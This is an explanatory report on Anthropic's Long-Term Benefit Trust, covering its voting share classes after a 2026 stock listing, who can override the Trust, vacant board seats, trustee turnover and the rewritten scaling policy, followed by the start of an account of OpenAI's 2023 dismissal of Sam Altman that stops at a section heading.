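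One reader objected that calling the Trust "powerless" was a great overstatement, because law and politics limit the powers of nearly every institution. The reader would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. The reader compared the Trust to an American president, whom nobody calls powerless just because Congress can override a veto. Another reader replied that a president effectively has no veto when the opposing party has a disciplined supermajority in Congress.

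Both readers could be right. The power to elect directors is worth having even if a united supermajority of stockholders can defeat it in a particular dispute. The readers disagreed about whether such a supermajority was likely to form at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company knew enough about its stockholders to judge.

They also disagreed about OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back six months earlier. The first reader pointed out that for much of the time Altman was out, bettors on prediction markets put the chance of his soon returning as chief executive below 50%, which suggested that the board might have won in slightly different circumstances. The second replied that the odds only reflected what the bettors knew at the time, and that the board could have been certain to lose for reasons they had not discovered.

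A third objection went further than Stein-Perlman had. This reader argued that most governance structures don't work very well, especially in extreme cases, and that outsiders should assume the same of a new one until they see good evidence, even if the company finds that evidence hard to publish.

Stein-Perlman eventually became less worried after reading the charter. At first, he thought all his concerns still stood in some form and called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update". He considered the thresholds fairly low until November 2025. He had suspected that Anthropic could bypass the Trust by amending a different part of the charter, which sets out who elects each director, but he decided that another clause prevented this.

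In later comments on the same post, he went further and tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He had tried to work out how many votes each investor held, but concluded that there was not enough public information to do so. For example, some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held which kind. He still wanted Anthropic to announce major changes to the Trust promptly. He also asked it to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious problems.

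### What the unpublished agreements could contain

As Stein-Perlman read the charter, one clause kept Anthropic's Class T stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it, and another prevented Anthropic from disempowering the holder while the stock existed. Together they would give the Trust a permanent veto, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's elaborate thresholds for changing the Trust's powers. He said that this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood something, and left the question unresolved.

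Two years later, the LessWrong forum writer loops (2026) came to a similar view in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The writer found no provision in the charter, as amended in September 2026, that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The Trust's stock could become ordinary common stock only if the Trust consented and supermajorities of several classes agreed. Since Anthropic had said that an override existed, the writer concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

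Delaware's rule on class votes supports the same conclusion, because it would prevent an ordinary charter amendment from taking away the Trust's seats while the trustees objected. A merger might have eliminated those seats if the charter's protections did not cover mergers. But a merger needs the board's approval, and from November 2024 the trustees could elect a board that would refuse.

The trust agreement was a more promising place for an override, because it determines who the trustees are and how they must use their stock. If a supermajority of stockholders could rewrite it, they could require the trustees to consent to a charter amendment, or replace them with people who would. The class vote would then offer no protection, because the trustees would no longer be free to refuse.

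This leaves it very unclear how strong the Trust was. If the amendment procedures shared by the trust agreement and the charter included the 75% board vote, the trustees could have defended themselves through the directors they had elected. If a stockholder vote was enough, the founders and investors could have acted alone. The second possibility fits better with Anthropic's statement that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

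The trust agreement also let the company enforce the Trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. Neither the percentage nor the holding period was public. Stein-Perlman first saw this as a straightforward way for investors to subvert the Trust. Someone he described as independent later told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if a trust breaks its own rules. He welcomed this explanation but had not verified it.

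A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take bad trustees to court, so someone else must be able to, which is probably why stockholders could enforce Anthropic's Trust. Enforcing a trust means holding the trustees to its terms, which is different from changing those terms. But Anthropic's trustees had a duty to ensure that the company combined its pursuit of profit with its mission, so stockholders who thought the trustees had neglected profit could claim that they had broken the Trust's rules. Such a claim might well fail, because the same duty also covered the mission and the people affected by the company's conduct, but the trustees would have to answer it.

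A second private contract, the Voting Agreement, may also have limited the trustees. The charter implied that the Trust was a party to it, and loops suggested that it might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If so, the Trust could have kept its stock, seats and veto but had less freedom than the charter suggested. On 7 October 2026, six weeks before the shares began trading, neither agreement was public, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter once more before the listing.

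## What can override the Trust now that Anthropic is a public company?

Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz. Outside stockholders can no longer outvote the founders in an ordinary stockholder vote, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Before the listing, investors had a large part in any override.

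Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it before trading began on 19 November under the symbol ANT. In September it had asked its existing stockholders to approve new voting power for the founders, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The plan borrowed heavily from Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders also have voting control that doesn't depend on their financial stake. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which quoted two people familiar with the plan as saying it would help protect the leaders from pressure by outside stockholders.

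### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
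| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | None |

Amazon and Google are among the business partners that hold non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock and gains a vote if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

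Such sales don't weaken the founders' voting control, because the Class F share gains votes as the number of Class A votes rises. If there are 1,000 Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 1,004, which is 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 2,008. The founders could sell or give away most of their own stock and the Class F share would still carry 50.1%.

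The Trust fills most of the board seats. The founders' votes normally decide who gets the remaining seats and whether every other proposal that goes to stockholders generally passes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's board majority should not be added together, because they are not shares of one vote. Together, the Trust and the founders can elect every director, and Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of Class A stock generally cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

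### How the founders direct their 50.1%

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, so he would presumably vote with the employees.

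Dario Amodei needs the support of three colleagues to win a vote in the LLC, or two besides his sister if she agrees with him. But that number falls as founders leave.

| Continuing founders | Needed to direct the Class F vote | Enough to prevent a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

With three founders left, two people could decide every ordinary stockholder vote at one of the world's most valuable companies.

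If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favor a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders cast 600 votes for it and 400 against. The Class F share's 1,004 votes then divide into about 602 for and 402 against, and the proposal passes with 60%. Public investors can settle an ordinary vote only in this situation, so founders who are losing the argument inside the LLC might prefer a deadlock to a compromise.

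Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that this rule depends on a quorum and that some LLC decisions need more than a simple majority. It doesn't identify those decisions. If they include voting to override the Trust, four founders might not be enough.

The founders also own Class A stock and can vote it as they like. Their holdings on 30 September 2026, as Financial Express lists them, total about 1.7 billion shares, including certain stock options. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, that is roughly 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say in the Class F vote. At the first trading price of $111.50, the remaining 2% of a typical founder's shares would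 be worth about $540 million, a large financial interest in the company that the trustees don't have.

### What it takes to overrule the Trust

Four founders can supply all the stockholder votes that Delaware law ordinarily requires for a charter amendment, a merger or a conversion. They could also supply the votes to end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

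But the board has to approve any of these changes first, and the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust can also use its class vote to protect its right to elect directors. So the Trust and the founders can ordinarily block each other's attempts to rewrite the charter. An override would remove the Trust's power to block the founders.

In a list of takeaways from the filing, Mowshowitz writes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share and can overrule the Trust "with the employees". He gives no percentage there, and "overrule" could mean ending the Trust's right to elect directors, replacing its trustees, or merely reversing a particular decision.

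The cover of the registration statement, the Reuters report at KSL and Mowshowitz's list do not give the exact rule for overriding the Trust. On the cover, Anthropic refers readers to the prospectus section "Description of Capital Stock" for more information. Readers would need that section, or the charter and the trust agreement, to find the thresholds, the acts they apply to, and any role for outside stockholders. Without those details, the claim that founders and employees can overrule the Trust rests on Mowshowitz's reading.

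Some of what is public fits his reading. On the cover, Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic also created a separate class of stock for its employees, Class E, which gives them no money and a vote only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". A company would have little reason to do this unless it wanted their consent, as employees, to some important change. But this doesn't show that consent from the employees and founders is enough, because the rule could also require a vote of the board or of Class A holders.

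An override may exist even though loops found none in the charter in force before the listing. Anthropic may have written a new one into the charter it adopted for the listing, or the earlier one may have stayed in the trust agreement, with the founders and employees replacing the investors as the people who can use it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing details. Suppose a company has seven founders, 3,000 other employees with one vote each, and 10 million public shares. Overriding its guardian requires the founders' special share and two-thirds of the employees' votes. Four founders and 2,000 employees could then override the guardian, and 1,001 employees could stop them. The public stockholders could neither override the guardian nor block an override, even if they all agreed.

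Now suppose the company needs 85% of the general vote, as Anthropic's earlier charter did under one of its tests, and the founders' special share counts towards it. The founders have 50.1%, so they need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the public shares. Holders of just over 30% of those shares could protect the guardian. Outside stockholders would therefore have a real veto, and employees would share in it only through the ordinary shares they own.

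The result also depends on whether Anthropic kept the 2024 charter's requirement that 75% of the directors approve. If it did, founders and employees could not overrule the Trust as long as the Trust's directors stood by it. Otherwise, they could act even if most of the board objected.

The distribution of Class E votes matters too. If each person gets one vote, a new hire has as much say as someone who has been there for five years. If votes depend on how much other stock an employee owns, early employees, who probably have the most money at stake, would have more say. And if only current employees can vote, managers influence who votes through hiring and firing.

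OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023, when they pressured its board by threatening to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's arrangement gives its staff a lawful way to take part in a similar dispute. This might protect the Trust, since the founders would have to persuade people who may agree with the trustees. But the founders run the company and can speak to the staff every day, while the trustees are outsiders many employees may never have met.

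### Who gained and who lost

The founders gained most. Under the earlier charter's test by groups, they needed Series A holders and later investors to agree to an override, and under its other test they had no special status among stockholders. Their shares now make up roughly 10% of the company, enough to block an 85% vote only if about a third of the stock carried no votes. But the Class F share gives them a veto over anything that requires a majority of the general vote, however small their stake becomes.

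The employees gained their own class of stock. Previously their votes counted only in the test that combined all voting stock, where any influence they had depended on how many voting shares they owned.

Early investors lost the special position that the test by groups had given them, as well as a guaranteed director. Before the listing, as loops sets out, the Trust elected four of seven directors, common stockholders elected the two Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. Some older versions of the charter had required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. The founders' 50.1% now applies to the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose.

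The change protects the Trust well against a group of investors who want higher profits, because they cannot outvote the founders, but much less well against the founders. The trustees would need protection most if they decided, for example, to replace the directors who supported Dario Amodei as chief executive. Four founders could then ask the employees to help them keep him.

### When the founders' share ends

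The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. It ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the LLC for 90 consecutive days. According to Lichtenberg, the share goes away at that point. According to Libnanews, the end of the 90 days starts a 450-day period, and Anthropic takes back the share, without payment, only after that period ends. If the share kept its votes throughout both periods, one or two remaining founders could control the general vote for almost eighteen months. Other events, including the dissolution of the LLC, can end the arrangement.

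The conditions for remaining a member therefore matter. If a founder had to stay employed at Anthropic to remain a member, directors elected by the Trust could in principle end the Class F share by dismissing five founders. The founders would presumably expect this and try to use the override first.

Once the founders' Class F share is gone, Class A holders decide general votes and elect the directors the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, though he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. His expectation depends on what happens to the override. If it requires the founders' share, nobody might be able to overrule the trustees once that share is gone. If the founders' role in it passes to Class A holders, public investors might gain a power they don't have today.

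The board is also divided into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term, Reuters reported. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one annual meeting. Most large American companies now elect every director each year.

With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. If stockholders elected all of them, a hostile buyer with most of the votes could win at most three seats at the first meeting and would have to wait another year for a majority. As long as the Trust elects most of the board, such a buyer could never win a majority through elections. The staggered terms would therefore matter most if Anthropic had lost both the founders' share and the Trust's.

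### If the Trust's share lapses or changes hands

The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date either, and its terms have their own rules for amendment. But Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the share will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The combinations below follow from the general rule that stockholders elect any directors whom no special class elects, although Anthropic's charter could set a different rule for when the Class T share no longer exists.

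| Special shares still in force | Who elects most directors | Who elects the rest | Who decides general votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class T | The Trust | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Class T only | The Trust | Class A holders | Class A holders |
| Class F only | Founder LLC | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
| Neither | Class A holders | Class A holders | Class A holders |

If the Trust's share lapsed while the founders' share remained, four founders could choose the whole board. The founders would gain the most from an override, and on Mowshowitz's reading an override is impossible without them. Employees would gain less, so their consent may be the most important check on the founders.

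A new holder of the Class T share would choose most of the directors, whatever that holder thought of Anthropic's mission. The charter's public benefit provisions would still bind those directors, but directors chosen by a holder indifferent to the mission could give it very little weight.

The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee, according to the Reuters report at KSL. The Trust's authority, which is supposed to provide independent oversight, has therefore allowed a founder to help select candidates for the board. Of the directors the Trust elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Reed Hastings is the lead independent director.

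### Insulation from the market, or control by seven people

Anthropic defends the founders' power as a way to protect its mission from investors. It calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. The company warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and could delay or abandon opportunities for its public benefit purpose. If Anthropic held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, stockholders who objected could sell their shares but could not elect directors who would release it. The company acknowledges that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

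Anthropic's structure spreads power more widely than at some comparable companies. SpaceX's recent listing concentrated control in Elon Musk, whereas Dario Amodei can lose a vote within the Founder LLC. Special voting stock is common. Data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not hurt investors, although founders of the most promising companies may find it easiest to insist on control. The data don't measure whether founders protect a public mission.

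The opposing reading is that Anthropic has moved power from many investors to seven close colleagues. The company warns that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other stockholders. The founders are insulated from stockholders' votes, but the share price still affects them because they own stock worth about $190 billion at the first trading price. Financially disinterested trustees are useful partly because people with that much at stake may misjudge how much risk to take. If the founders can remove the trustees' power with the help of employees, many of whom also own stock, the Trust is strongest when the founders already agree with it.

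Outside stockholders don't always want profit at the public's expense, either. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted activist stockholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. If Anthropic's stockholders brought a similar proposal about the dangers of its models, four founders could defeat it even if every other Class A stockholder voted for it.

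## Has the Trust used its power?

The Trust has elected directors, though usually long after it gained the right to do so. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its trustees also advise the company privately, so outsiders can't see what they recommend or whether the company takes their advice.

### How long the seats stayed empty

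| Seat | Open to the Trust from | Filled | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2023 at the latest | May 2024 | Jay Kreps |
| Second | July 2024 | May 2025 | Reed Hastings |
| Third | November 2024 | February 2026 | Chris Liddell, on the likeliest count |
| Fourth | April 2026 at the latest, once the board had seven seats | April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan |
| First again | May 2026 | Still vacant on 7 October 2026 | None |

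In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust "elects a subset of the board (presently one of five seats)", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees had the right to fill that seat but had not yet done so. They chose Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, the same month that Stein-Perlman asked whether the Trust was powerless. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, took the second seat ten months after it became available.

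The third seat was harder to fill because it was already occupied. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) lists the five directors after Hastings joined: Hastings, Kreps, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Trust could not choose three of the five unless one of the Amodeis or Razavi left, or held a seat that belonged to the Trust. The board eventually grew to seven. Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined in February 2026, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April. This gave the Trust its majority without any founder or investor leaving the board.

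When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that directors chosen by the Trust now made up most of the board. This came seventeen months after the charter first allowed it and seventeen months before Anthropic's public deadline of September 2027. Whether the Trust was late depends on which date one uses.

The delay could have left the Trust exposed to an override. Until November 2025, while the stockholder thresholds were still low, the Trust's best defense was the rule that 75% of the board had to agree. But between November 2024 and May 2025 the board had only four sitting directors, and Kreps was the only one the Trust had publicly chosen. If the rule counted sitting directors, the other three could have approved an override without him. If the trustees had heard of such a plan, they could have filled their empty seats quickly, but only by finding willing candidates at short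 notice.

The Trust's majority then lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust and who could find no timetable for replacing Kreps. The seat was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a model's release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Amodei's tie-break would have allowed the release. With Kreps or a like-minded successor in the fourth seat, the board would have stopped it by four votes to three.

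Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that the Trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the Trust can hold a majority of seats even when its directors are not a majority of those serving. Only the trustees can fill the Trust's empty seats.

### Which directors were the Trust's?

For several months outsiders could not tell which directors were the Trust's. Anthropic credited the Trust with choosing Kreps and Hastings when they joined, but when Liddell joined it said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. Kingston first inferred from the April announcement that Liddell must have been the Trust's choice. After Stein-Perlman suggested otherwise, Kingston decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors.

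If he was right, the trustees would have little independent control, because the Trust's majority would depend on the vote of Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and runs the company with her brother.

Liddell is the more likely Trust appointee, though, because the seat counts then fit Anthropic's announcement. If the Trust chose him, it had two of five directors before he joined, three of six afterwards and four of seven once Narasimhan arrived, so April 2026 would be the first time it had a majority. If Daniela Amodei had held a Trust seat all along, the Trust would have had three of five directors from May 2025, and Anthropic would have had no reason to present the majority as new eleven months later. The October list by loops also includes Liddell, and not Daniela Amodei, among the Trust's directors. Anthropic could have settled the question in February by saying whether the Trust chose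 Liddell.

### Who the trustees are

Nine people are publicly known to have served as trustees. Five had left by October 2026, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only founding trustee who remained.

| Trustee | Background | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Serving, as chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Serving |
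| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Serving since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Serving since October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | Left in December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left in April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Left in January 2026 |
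| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Left in January 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | Left in August 2026 |

The Trust was designed for five members and, going by the announced appointments and departures, has not had five since December 2023. Christiano's departure left three, and Fontaine's appointment made it four. The Trust was back to three when Bahl and Robinson finished their terms on the day it announced Cuéllar's appointment. Bernanke joined in July, making it four, but Cuéllar left in August. From then until October, three people held the right to elect most of the directors of a company valued at nearly $1 trillion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that one place was still open after Stubbs joined.

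The trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026). When Fontaine joined, he mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei, so at least one candidate had spoken with the executives he would help oversee. It is sensible for candidates to meet the company's leaders before taking on such a role, but this contact also gives those leaders a chance to discourage a candidate they dislike, or to persuade the trustees against one.

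One-year terms mean that a trustee who turns out to be unsuitable need not stay long, but one who wants to stay has to keep the approval of colleagues who may prefer to avoid conflict. High turnover also makes it harder for trustees to question experts. Two of the four trustees in late October 2026 had joined since July, and they had to learn how Anthropic worked while it was preparing one of the largest stock market listings in history.

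### What the trustees are told

The trustees' right to request information is only useful if they know what to ask for. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards it needs before training or releasing more capable models, partly solved this. Under the versions from late 2024 onward, Anthropic tested whether a new model had dangerous abilities and wrote up the results in a capability report. Before going ahead, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy had to share their decision and the report with the board and the trustees. The board also had to consult the Trust when changing the policy.

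These rules let the trustees regularly see the decisions that mattered most for safety, but not veto them. If a report worried the trustees, they could complain to the chief executive and try to persuade the company to act, but they could not force it to without changing its directors.

Trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on its decision to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. Holding back a model costs the company sales, so this was the kind of decision Anthropic created the Trust for. But Anthropic's managers may have wanted the same limits. Crediting the trustees with the outcome would require knowing what the company had planned before it heard from them.

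### The policy rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge was the closest thing the company had to a public promise to put safety before growth, and a body protecting the mission might be expected to defend it.

Because the existing policy required consultation, the trustees should have had a chance to comment before the board approved the change. If they objected, their position was weak partly because they had been entitled to elect most of the board for fifteen months and had not done so. Even after Liddell joined in the middle of that month, the Trust had elected only three of the six directors.

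It is also quite possible that the trustees agreed. A trustee could believe that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors continue, and might make things worse by leaving the most capable models to less careful developers. Anthropic has kept to a similar position since. Mowshowitz concludes from its registration statement that the company will accept outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

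When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, it described the Trust as a body that keeps the company's governance in balance but did not mention what the trustees had advised about rewriting the pledge. If they had supported the change, a short statement of their reasons would have told the public that people with no financial stake had examined it. The public would also have learned something if the trustees had opposed it, namely that the company had overruled its own safeguard. Without a statement, the public knows that the Trust did not prevent a major weakening of the company's commitments but cannot tell whether it tried to.

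### Good governance or AI safety?

The trustees' backgrounds largely support Mowshowitz's view that the Trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety one. Anthropic's registration statement describes them as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees serving in October 2026 clearly covered the last three areas between them, but unlike Christiano, none had made a career in AI safety research.

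Kingston makes a similar point in more detail. He thinks foreign policy and economic disruption are probably well represented, but the danger that people lose control of AI systems is less so. As evidence on the other side, he notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't mean he could spot a flaw in a technical argument that a particular model is safe.

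The Trust's choice of directors supports the same conclusion. When Kreps joined, Anthropic emphasized that his experience building technology companies would help in its next phase of growth, a reason any investor would have welcomed. The case for Narasimhan was closer to the Trust's purpose, since he had overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until tests show it is safe, though, like Kreps, he is not an AI specialist.

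These choices are defensible. A director who has run a large company may be harder for a chief executive to intimidate than a researcher who has never sat on a board, and Anthropic already employs many safety researchers whom directors can consult. Safety experts are also hard to keep, because people who know enough about AI safety to be good trustees tend to have other work that conflicts with the role. Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at a government institute, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Such conflicts explain why the Trust lost two experts, but they are a weaker excuse for not having replaced them two and a half years later.

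The complaint that the trustees are too close to management is based mainly on Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company, so there was evidently no long waiting period between the two jobs. Nothing suggests he did favors for the executives while he was a trustee, but his example could influence other trustees. Trustees may have no financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but if they can hope for a senior job there later, they have a reason not to antagonize the people who would hire them. Barring former trustees from working for the company for a year or two would remove much of this temptation.

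Anthropic's defenders can reply that the Trust is a backstop. Its designers expected it to intervene rarely, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that "Stability is a key". On this view, the trustees work mostly through private conversations, and a public fight with the chief executive would be a sign that those conversations had failed. Departing trustees Bahl and Robinson both praised the company's leaders. Their praise appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, where complaints were unlikely, but no departing trustee is known to have criticized the company elsewhere.

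The trustees' job has also been easy so far because investors were keen to fund Anthropic. Mowshowitz counts about $141 billion raised, very little of which the company has spent. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that in its first years on the stock market, Anthropic will ask investors for patience while it spends billions. Conflicts between safety and revenue that the company could once settle quietly may become more expensive.

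The backstop argument explains why the trustees have rarely been seen to act, but not why there are empty seats, since a backstop has to be in place before an emergency. If a seat were vacant when the trustees wanted to stop a dangerous release, they would first have to find a suitable director and persuade that person to join a board in the middle of a fight with its chief executive. Amodei would still have the casting vote in the meantime.

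## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

Four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Tuesday, the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Much of the story came out only later, through a law firm's review in 2024 and sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which a jury in Oakland, California, heard in spring 2026.

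### The board's legal position

The nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of companies. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the nonprofit owned a small company that ran two for-profit ones. This small company was the general partner (the partner in charge) of OpenAI LP and also managed a second company further down the chain, in which Microsoft held 49%.

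Outside investors and employees had all agreed in writing that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership. A separate agreement, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit" and warned that the company might never make one. No investor had a seat on the board. Confino (2023) pointed out in Fortune that week that Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars but couldn't tell it what to do.

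Nobody outside the board could choose or remove its members either. The nonprofit's bylaws, filed with the California attorney general in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the serving directors the corporation's only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect directors and to remove them with or without cause. A majority was enough, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

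The bylaws also required at least 48 hours' notice to every director before a special board meeting, even if given by phone or email. But the members could act in writing, without a meeting or notice, if enough of them signed to win a vote with everyone present. On a board of six, that took four signatures. If these rules still applied in 2023, four directors could have removed the other two before either of them knew. The four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed the chief executive. With only three signatures, the directors would have had to call a meeting that Altman could attend.

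### The complaints against Altman

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology.

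Sutskever gave sworn pretrial testimony on 1 October 2025. In the pages released as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

The independent directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the release. McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight, and warnings from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

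After Sutskever discussed his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

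The evidence in the memo about Altman was largely secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her account of why Altman had left a previous job, but he did not check it with the executive who was her source. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not speak to a number of the people it named, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. Asked why he had not done so, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

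Toner's seat on the board was also in doubt that autumn. In October she had co-written a paper which said that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to rush or bypass their own safety reviews. Sutskever remembered it mainly for praising Anthropic, and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and supported the idea at least once, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

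### Friday: the dismissal

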